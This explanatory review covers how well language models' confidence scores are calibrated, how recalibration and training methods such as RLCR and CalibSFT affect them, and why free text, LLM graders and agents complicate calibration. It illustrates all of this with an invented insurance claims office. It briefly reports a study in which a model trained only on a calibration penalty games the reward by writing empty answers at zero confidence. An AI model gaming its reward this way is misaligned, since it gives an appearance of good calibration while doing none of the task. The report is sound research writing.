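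The same problem affects recalibration. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression to token confidence measured after the full prompt, then applied it to token confidence measured after the bare question. The average Brier score was 0.320, compared with 0.196 for a function fitted on scores from the bare question. If the invented claims office rewrites its date-extraction prompt, it should treat its recalibration function as outdated, even if the model and the dates it extracts stay the same.

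How strictly an office grades answers can matter nearly as much. When Kim and Kang accepted only exact matches as correct, the gap in ECE changed by 0.181 after the bare question but hardly changed after the full prompt. Switching between ways of estimating calibration error changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options. In that format, the gap in ECE changed by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and which of token confidence and stated confidence had the higher AUROC never changed. The smaller effect is another reason for the office to have its model pick the cause of damage from a list. Kim and Kang did not test commercial models, long answers, or models that reason before they answer.

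The models also rated answers they had not written. On trivia questions, one accepted form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than another. Correct answers received only 0.056 more on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer received more. The models gave absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.183. If its model rates dates that a claimant typed into a web form, the office can expect low confidence for a nonsensical date but little help in spotting one that is off by a week.

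### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A good confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should usually change when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, proposed three measures for this:

- Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the prompt is reworded and the model gives an equivalent answer.
- Stability is high if confidence stays the same across different wordings of one answer.
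- Sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidence.

Robustness and stability have the same form:

$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sd}_i,$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidence scores for question $i$, taken across the prompts for robustness and across the wordings of the answer for stability. Sensitivity compares the most common answer with the rarest one. It is the average difference in confidence between those two answers, minus the average difference among wordings of the most common answer, with any minus sign dropped.

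Suppose the invented office's model reads a letter ten times and gives 28 April in seven readings and 3 May in three. If every reading gets a confidence of 0.9, the stability for this letter is 1 and the sensitivity is 0. If 28 April always gets 0.9 and 3 May always gets 0.3, the stability is still 1 but the sensitivity is 0.6.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without being sensitive to the answer, as Xia and colleagues showed with a simulation. They gave each question a difficulty and made the confidence score depend only on that. The scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent in most published comparisons, but their sensitivity was zero. In the office, such a score could help a handler identify letters that are hard to read, but not choose between two dates for the same letter.

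Xia and colleagues then tested 10 methods on 11 models. The table gives the averages for five methods on two sets of questions, SciQ (science exam questions) and PopQA (factual questions, many about obscure subjects).

| Source of confidence (SciQ / PopQA) | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
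| Probability of "true" | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Stated confidence was very robust and stable, but this may be because models state nearly the same value each time. A model that always stated 95 would be perfectly robust and stable. The low sensitivity of stated confidence and the earlier finding that models reuse a few high values both fit this explanation. The robustness and stability figures also look better than they are, because a score that was randomly 0 or 1 still had a stability of 0.72 in the simulation.

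The robustness of token confidence seems to contradict Kim and Kang's results, probably because the two studies varied their prompts differently. Xia and colleagues used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", all of which asked for a concise answer. Kim and Kang found the largest changes when they added such a request to a prompt that had none. Minor rewording may therefore be fairly safe, but changing what the prompt asks for is not.

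These measures don't need correctness labels, so the office could run them on letters that nobody has checked. However, sensitivity doesn't show whether confidence is higher for the right answer. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the wrong date and 0.3 to the right one gets the same sensitivity score as a model that does the reverse, and only labels can distinguish the two. Xia and colleagues left out sample agreement because their measures also rely on repeated answers.

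### Calibration in developers' own reports

An office might look for calibration results in the report that a developer publishes with a model, often called a system card or model card. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent ones, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine contained results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. They call their review an illustration, not a complete survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had described how training on human feedback affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers now omit calibration by convention, since many of these benchmarks already come with the correctness labels needed to measure it.

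Newer reports from Anthropic cover related behaviour but do not measure calibration in this sense. The honesty section of the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a test of factual knowledge that scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

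Such a score depends on whether the model knows when to abstain, but at only one level of confidence. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

so answering pays whenever $p$ is above 0.5. An office that wants to accept dates without review only when they are 95% likely to be right cannot tell from this score whether the model's 0.95 means 0.95.

Other findings are descriptions rather than measurements. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how new certain ideas were in a biology exercise. That is a useful warning to researchers, but it doesn't show whether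 a model's confidence about dates in letters can be trusted.

### What an office can infer from a published figure

A published calibration figure applies to one version of a model with one prompt, one source of confidence, one set of questions and one rule for grading answers. Changing only the questions can change the figure greatly. Xia and colleagues found that the average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.15 on science questions and 0.61 on PopQA, with the same models and method.

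An average error can also hide a much larger error in the scores that matter most to an office. Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.069, as Claude Opus 4.6 does on ConfidenceBench, and gives 30% of its answers a confidence of 0.95. If all the error were in that group, the gap there would be 0.069 / 0.30 = 0.23, and only 72% of those answers would be right. An office that acted on them without review would expect one error in 20 but get more than one in four, even on the benchmark's own questions.

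Published figures can still help an office decide what to test. If a model did as badly as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the office needs strong evidence in the model's favour before relying on its stated confidence. A method with almost no sensitivity is a poor choice for picking between two readings of a letter. Results on several sets of questions deserve more weight than a result on one. The most relevant results come from tests where the model extracts facts from a document, as it would in the office, but none of ConfidenceBench's four categories tests this.

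The office's own test can be fairly small. If about 95% of the dates scored 0.95 are right, a random sample of 200 of them is enough to estimate their accuracy to within about three percentage points. The test has to use the same model version, prompt and output format that the office will use for real claims, and it should draw recent letters at random, including handwritten and badly scanned ones.

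## Can a language model's confidence be corrected, or trained to be right?

If the invented office's test shows that the model's scores are wrong, the office can correct the scores without changing the model, or someone can train the model to give better ones.

### Recalibration on the office's own cases

Correcting the scores takes less work than training the model, and the office already does it for its fraud model. The same methods work on token confidence, stated confidence and sample agreement once the office has correctness labels for a few hundred letters. Platt scaling stretches and shifts the log-odds of a score. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the office has to cap such scores first, for example at 0.99.

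Correcting confidence scores can greatly reduce their ECE. Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, compared ways of detecting whether a translated technical requirement has changed its meaning, for instance from "shall respond" to "should respond". Most of them used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The raw confidence scores of five versions of the system had an ECE between 0.120 and 0.464. Platt scaling cut the ECE to less than 0.02 for all five versions, and from 0.464 to 0.001 for the version with the highest raw ECE.

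Ahir measured these errors on 700 pairs of general sentences, not on requirements. In the simplest version, which used a single request, the model reported a change of meaning for nearly every pair and was right 51% of the time. Its raw ECE of 0.452 implies an average confidence of about 0.96. A constant score of 0.51 would also have brought the ECE close to zero. Ahir gives no AUROC for the scores, so we can't tell whether the scores ranked the verdicts better than a constant would.

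The corrected figures also look too good to come from new data. On 700 new pairs, a perfectly calibrated constant score of 0.51 would have an average ECE of about 0.015 by chance. Ahir reports an ECE of 0.000 for isotonic regression in all five versions. Isotonic regression always achieves this on the cases used to fit it, but would rarely do so on others. Ahir writes that the fitting used validation data, but does not say how many pairs were left for the test.

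Recalibration is also limited when many answers share the highest score. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and that GPT-4o did on 22.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every set of questions.

Suppose the invented office's model gives a confidence of 1.0 to 450 of 1,000 dates, and 405 of those are right. Recalibration changes all 450 scores to 0.90. The new score matches the share of dates that are right, but the 45 wrong dates still have the same score as the 405 right ones, so the office must either accept the whole group or review all of it.

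The office needs a second source of information to split the group. It could fit a function to both stated confidence and sample agreement, or add facts about the letter, such as whether it is handwritten. The result is a small classical model that predicts the language model's errors. Unlike correcting a single score, this can improve the ranking.

### How training affects calibration

Language models are better calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, than at the end of training. In pretraining, the model's predictions of text are graded with the logarithmic score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why this leads to calibration. If the responses whose probability is above some level make up 60% of what the model generates but only 50% of the real text, scaling their probabilities down would improve the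 score. Pretraining should therefore already have made this adjustment if the model is flexible enough to allow it.

A well-known figure in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that, on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each option was right. They no longer did after reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a reward, and highly rewarded answers become more likely. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but its report is still one of the few from a developer to show calibration before and after this stage.

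*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three open models: the pretrained Mistral 7B, a version of it trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version of that second model trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both used a proper scoring rule, while the preference training did not.

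Many current models also learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A small calculation shows why this leads to overconfidence. Suppose the date in a letter is 3 March with probability 0.6 and 13 March with probability 0.4, and the model writes "3 March" in a share $s$ of its attempts. The expected logarithmic score is best at $s = 0.6$. The expected reward for correctness is

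$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. The reward therefore pushes the model to write "3 March" every time. Token confidence and sample agreement both approach 1, although the answer is right only 60% of the time. The reward ignores stated confidence, so this training has no way to correct it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how such a reward affects stated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model gave almost every answer a confidence above 0.9, so ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high. The model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

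A pretrained model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when the confidence figures it writes out when prompted are far off. The untrained model's written figures, for example, had an ECE of 0.53.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tests developers use to compare models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

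If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever the guess has some chance of being right, even at $p = 0.01$. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

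Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t.$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. An office that wanted an answer only when it was 95% likely to be right would need a penalty of 19 points. Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, its size will determine whether a cautious model or a bold one does better.

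The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from benchmarks, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two kinds of grading and compare them. The remedy would also teach a model only when to answer, not how to give accurate confidence scores. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much below the 0.37 from rewarding correctness alone.

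### A reward for accurate confidence

To train the number itself, Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

For an answer that is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

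$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p - \bigl[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. In the example of the two dates, "3 March" with a confidence of 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36, and "13 March" with 0.4 has 0.16. Reporting a confidence of 1 for "3 March" lowers its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.20.

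Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by assigning a confidence of 0 to an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

The choice of penalty matters too. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, honest reporting has an expected reward of

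$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

For "3 March" the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. If the model writes "30 February" with a confidence of 0, the answer is certainly wrong but there is no penalty, so the reward is 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward for an impossible date than for its best available answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

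With the logarithmic score, a larger reward for correctness narrows this range but never removes it. Damani and colleagues proved that the best answer always wins only if the reward for correctness is large enough to cover the penalty for a correct answer at confidence $q$ minus the penalty for a wrong answer at the same $q$. For the Brier score this difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0.

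They tested this with a guessing game in which one of five options comes up at random in each round, with unknown probabilities. The model saw up to five earlier results and had to predict the next one, or could give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave the invalid answer almost every time. The one trained with the Brier penalty kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where a real answer more often has a good chance of being right, the logarithmic version did not default to invalid answers, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than the Brier version's, at 59.5% against 62.1%.

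### What RLCR achieved

The training set had 20,000 questions. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the training would include questions the model could not be sure about. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The third row uses a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the answers were correct.

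| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six unfamiliar sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, scored by a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the rise in AUROC is the stronger result, because recalibration alone could not have produced it.

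On unfamiliar questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science, the model trained with RLCR had less than half the ECE of the model trained only for correctness. Its ECE of 0.21 is still too high for an office to take the scores at face value. When the model gave contradictory answers to the same question, their confidence scores sometimes added up to more than 1.

The gains depended on the model and the task. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. On mathematics problems, RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model's confidence scores were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

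Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Models that never state low confidence

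Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) that this limits RLCR. They sampled ten answers per question from three open models on a large set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

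Their analysis treats each confidence value as an action that the model takes with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating value $i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all values, training pushes the logit of value $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A model may almost never state the right confidence, and it learns little from the few attempts when it does. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 0.60 in the other. Training then pushes the model towards 0.60 about 250 times more weakly than if it stated each value half the time.

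Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using a narrow range of confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. If $r$ is the share of correct answers, each answer gets the confidence target

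$$\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}c.$$

For a question that the model answers correctly 30 times out of 50, $r$ is 0.6, so the correct answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the model also learns to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of answers for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence scores of all these answers, but on the reasoning of only the correct ones.

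The method was tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. The training data contained only mathematics, so the results on the general questions show how well the method works outside mathematics.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
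| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE and average AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, without lowering average accuracy. RLCR alone also ranked answers better than the original model, so a narrow range of starting values slows learning but does not prevent it. On its own, CalibSFT almost halved ECE on general questions but made ranking on them worse, which an office that looked only at ECE would have missed.

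### A preregistered attempt that failed

Cacioli had found the same need for low-confidence examples in a smaller experiment a few months earlier, which aimed to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one run the confidence that otherwise takes ten runs to estimate. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Because the targets depended on correctness and not only on agreement between answers, a wrong answer that the model repeated ten times got a low target.

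Cacioli registered the plan and success criteria in advance. The training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered criteria, these results meant stopping.

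In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%.

The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of the answers at 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those at 5%, 22.3% were right, so the ECE was about 0.18. Recalibration suits this case well because the scores already separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would remove nearly all the calibration error. The result comes from one training run on one small model, and Cacioli calls for a replication.

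### Calibrating the decision token

The methods above train stated confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, January 2026) studies token confidence in models that reason and then choose from a fixed list. This confidence is the probability of the decision token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" when moderating a message.

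Researchers sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The decision changed in at least 92% of cases, and the new decision token also had a probability close to 1. The token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, which helps explain why token confidence works less well for reasoning models.

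Rewarding well-calibrated attempts cannot help if the model rarely makes them. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore changed the training of the decision token directly. They still trained the reasoning with the ordinary reward for correctness. If the decision is correct, training raises the probability of its token towards 1. If it is wrong, training moves the probabilities towards an even split among the options.

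The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on two sets of questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Each trained version learned from 500 CommonsenseQA examples and none from OpenBookQA.

| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 0.210 | 88.4% | 0.107 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 79.1% | 0.088 | 89.8% | 0.048 |
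| Reward for correctness only | 81.8% | 0.170 | 92.8% | 0.067 |
| Calibration-aware training | 79.2% | 0.129 | 93.7% | 0.019 |

Yaldiz and colleagues call the differences in accuracy from ordinary reinforcement learning marginal, which fits most of their 12 comparisons, but on CommonsenseQA this model was 2.7 percentage points less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone, without reasoning, often gave better calibration but usually lower accuracy. They report no AUROC, so the results do not show how well the new scores separate right decisions from wrong ones.

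The training target also builds in some overconfidence. If a decision among $K$ options is right with probability $p$, the average target for its token is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

With two options and $p = 0.6$, training pushes confidence toward 0.8. The even split keeps the chosen option from scoring below another option, since the decision would then contradict the reasoning. An office could correct the remaining overconfidence by recalibrating the scores on its own cases.

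### Which methods need access to the model

Only recalibration works with every model, because it leaves the model unchanged. RLCR, CalibSFT and the training of decision tokens all change the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. An office can apply these methods to an open-weight model it runs itself, but it depends on the developer to apply them to a closed commercial model. The decision-token method also needs token probabilities whenever the model is used.

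Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used this kind of fine-tuning to train OpenAI's hosted GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence, then tested it on kinds of questions outside its training data. Supervised targets like Cacioli's could work with such a service, but reinforcement learning with a custom reward requires more control over the training process.

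An office that uses a closed model could also train a small open model to score its output. This would be similar to the second model in Damani and colleagues' comparison, which read each question together with the first model's written reasoning and answer. If the provider does not return the reasoning, the small model would have to work without it. This approach requires labelled cases and an extra model run for each letter, but it leaves the closed model unchanged.

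All of these training methods also depend on answers that somebody can mark as right or wrong. The office has such labels for dates and causes of damage, but not for the summaries.

The invented office should first recalibrate, then check AUROC on letters it did not use for fitting. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, further recalibration will not help, and the office needs a different source of confidence, a second model or a retrained one. A retrained model also needs recalibration, because the office's letters will be unfamiliar to any model that learned its confidence from trivia or mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR with and without CalibSFT still had an ECE of about 0.2 to 0.3.

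## Why is calibration harder for free text, long documents and multi-step agents?

The invented claims office can recalibrate its model's confidence in dates because each date is clearly right or wrong and the office has many past letters involving the same question. A free-text summary or a twenty-step task often meets neither condition.

### When an output is partly right

Suppose the model summarizes a letter in 20 claims, each with a 97% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is correct is

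$$0.97^{20} = 0.54.$$

The chance that the summary contains at most two errors is 98%. A confidence score of 0.54 or 0.98 could be right for the same summary, depending on what the office means by "correct".

Errors in a summary are rarely independent. If the model confuses the tenant with the owner, several claims will be wrong together. With every claim still 97% likely to be correct, the share of fully correct summaries could range from 40%, if no summary has more than one error, to 97%, if all the errors fall in the same few summaries. The office therefore can't calculate a score for the whole summary from the scores of its claims, and has to label some whole summaries as well.

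Claim scores are usually more useful to a handler than one score for the whole answer, because they show which sentence to check. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to split answers into claims of at most 15 words. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in repeated answers, by a separate check, or by a mixture of the two, and then recalibrated the scores. On trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of the whole answer. But the AUROC was lower, at 0.623 against 0.765, so the claim scores were worse at separating correct from incorrect.

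A text's score depends on how it is split into claims. "A hose burst on 28 April and soaked the kitchen" could count as one claim or two. If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 in the first case and 1 out of 2 in the second. *DECK* (2026) lists two other open problems. Repeated answers may reorder or rephrase their content, so software has to work out which claims match. The same claim can also appear in different words with different token probabilities, and it is unclear which probability should count as its confidence. Claim scores also don't account for omissions, since every claim in a summary can be true even if the summary leaves out that the house was empty for three months.

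In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided these ambiguities by choosing tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so that software could mark every number and row without a human or a second model. They tested more than 50 language models and found that confidence often failed to separate correct from incorrect single items, but separated correct from incorrect lines more clearly. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking correct output above incorrect output. When the researchers altered earlier parts of an answer, later errors depended more on how much of all the preceding text was correct than on whether the items just before were correct.

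They also distinguish two ways of computing AUROC. One pools the items from all answers, and the other compares only items within the same answer. The office needs the second measure, because a score that is high for easy letters and low for hard ones can do well on the pooled measure without helping a handler find the wrong sentence in any one summary.

Better methods can make claim scores more useful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence for each claim in a long answer, and other methods remove doubtful claims with a statistical guarantee. But more data won't settle what counts as a correct summary. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider both confidence and correctness still undefined for open-ended text, because there is no single target answer whose probability could be measured. The office can avoid most of the difficulty by narrowing the task. If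 the model fills in a form with the date, the cause, the rooms affected and whether anyone was living there, each field has its own label, and an omission shows up as an empty field.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Checking 20 claims in each of 1,000 summaries requires 20,000 labels, so developers often use another language model to grade the claims (LLM-as-a-judge). The grading model's errors then look like errors of the system under test.

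Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by two rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct outputs that it marks as correct, and $q_0$ the share of incorrect outputs that it marks as incorrect. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the expected measured accuracy is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose 95% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.95 are correct, and the grader mislabels 10% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so a perfectly calibrated system appears overconfident by nine percentage points. If the office recalibrated on these labels, it would lower a correct score of 0.95 to 0.86.

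The bias reverses below 50% accuracy. When true accuracy is 50%, the same grader measures 50%, but when true accuracy is 20%, it measures 26%. The system therefore looks overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones.

If the office knows the two rates, it can reverse the calculation:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.86+0.9-1}{0.9+0.9-1} = 0.95.$$

Handlers have to label some of the outputs that the model graded to estimate the two rates. Suppose the model grades 1,000 outputs, and the office estimates the rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs labelled by handlers. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy of about 88% to 100%, so the test cannot distinguish a calibrated score of 0.95 from one that is seven points too high. Grading more outputs by machine would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes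 from the 100 labelled correct outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find which kind of output needs more human labels.

The correction also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on the labelled sample as on everything else. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption is more fragile when an office compares two models. Suppose both are 95% accurate, but the grader wrongly rejects 10% of one model's correct summaries and 5% of the other's, perhaps because it favours the other's style. Their measured accuracies are then 86% and 91%. Amit and colleagues also cite evidence that a bias shared by the grader and the confidence score systematically distorts AUROC, which measures ranking. If both favour fluent text, for instance, the score will look better at finding errors than it is.

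Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a grader with a fallible person measures only how often the two agree. An office can correct for the person's errors if it knows how common they are and if the person and the grader err independently. But both may misread the same ambiguous sentence, and then the correction fails.

Odd results can signal problems with the labels. On questions built around common misconceptions, Abbasli and colleagues report an ECE of 0.412 for their claim scores with GPT-4o, against 0.118 for temperature scaling, and attribute the higher figure to confident false claims. But the error rate, averaged over all cut-offs for accepting an answer, was only 0.2%. The labels must have counted nearly every answer as correct, so the high ECE would reflect underconfidence. The result therefore doesn't clearly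 show how claim scores behave on such questions.

More data helps if it consists of careful human labels. A narrower task, such as giving a date, helps more because ordinary software can compare the answer with a known correct date, without a grader.

### When early errors change later steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using the result of each action, such as a search, to choose the next one. In the office, an agent might read a letter, look up the policy, request the repairer's invoice and draft a decision. If it misreads the date, it may look up last year's policy, and it can then do every later step correctly but with the wrong policy.

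If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a task of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, one of 50 steps 61%, and one of 100 steps 37%. Real steps are linked. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, Lin and colleagues give the probability that both succeed as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two steps each have a 0.9 chance of being correct, the chance that both are correct is 0.81 if they are independent and 0.855 if their correlation is 0.5. Calibrated scores for the separate steps are therefore not enough to calculate a calibrated score for the whole task.

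Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and sorted them by the source of the uncertainty, the method used to estimate it, and the stage of the agent's work. They list three sources that agents add to ambiguity and missing knowledge: unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate over steps, and false agreement between agents that share weaknesses. For example, if an agent relies on an outdated policy database, analysing the model's own uncertainty will not reveal the problem.

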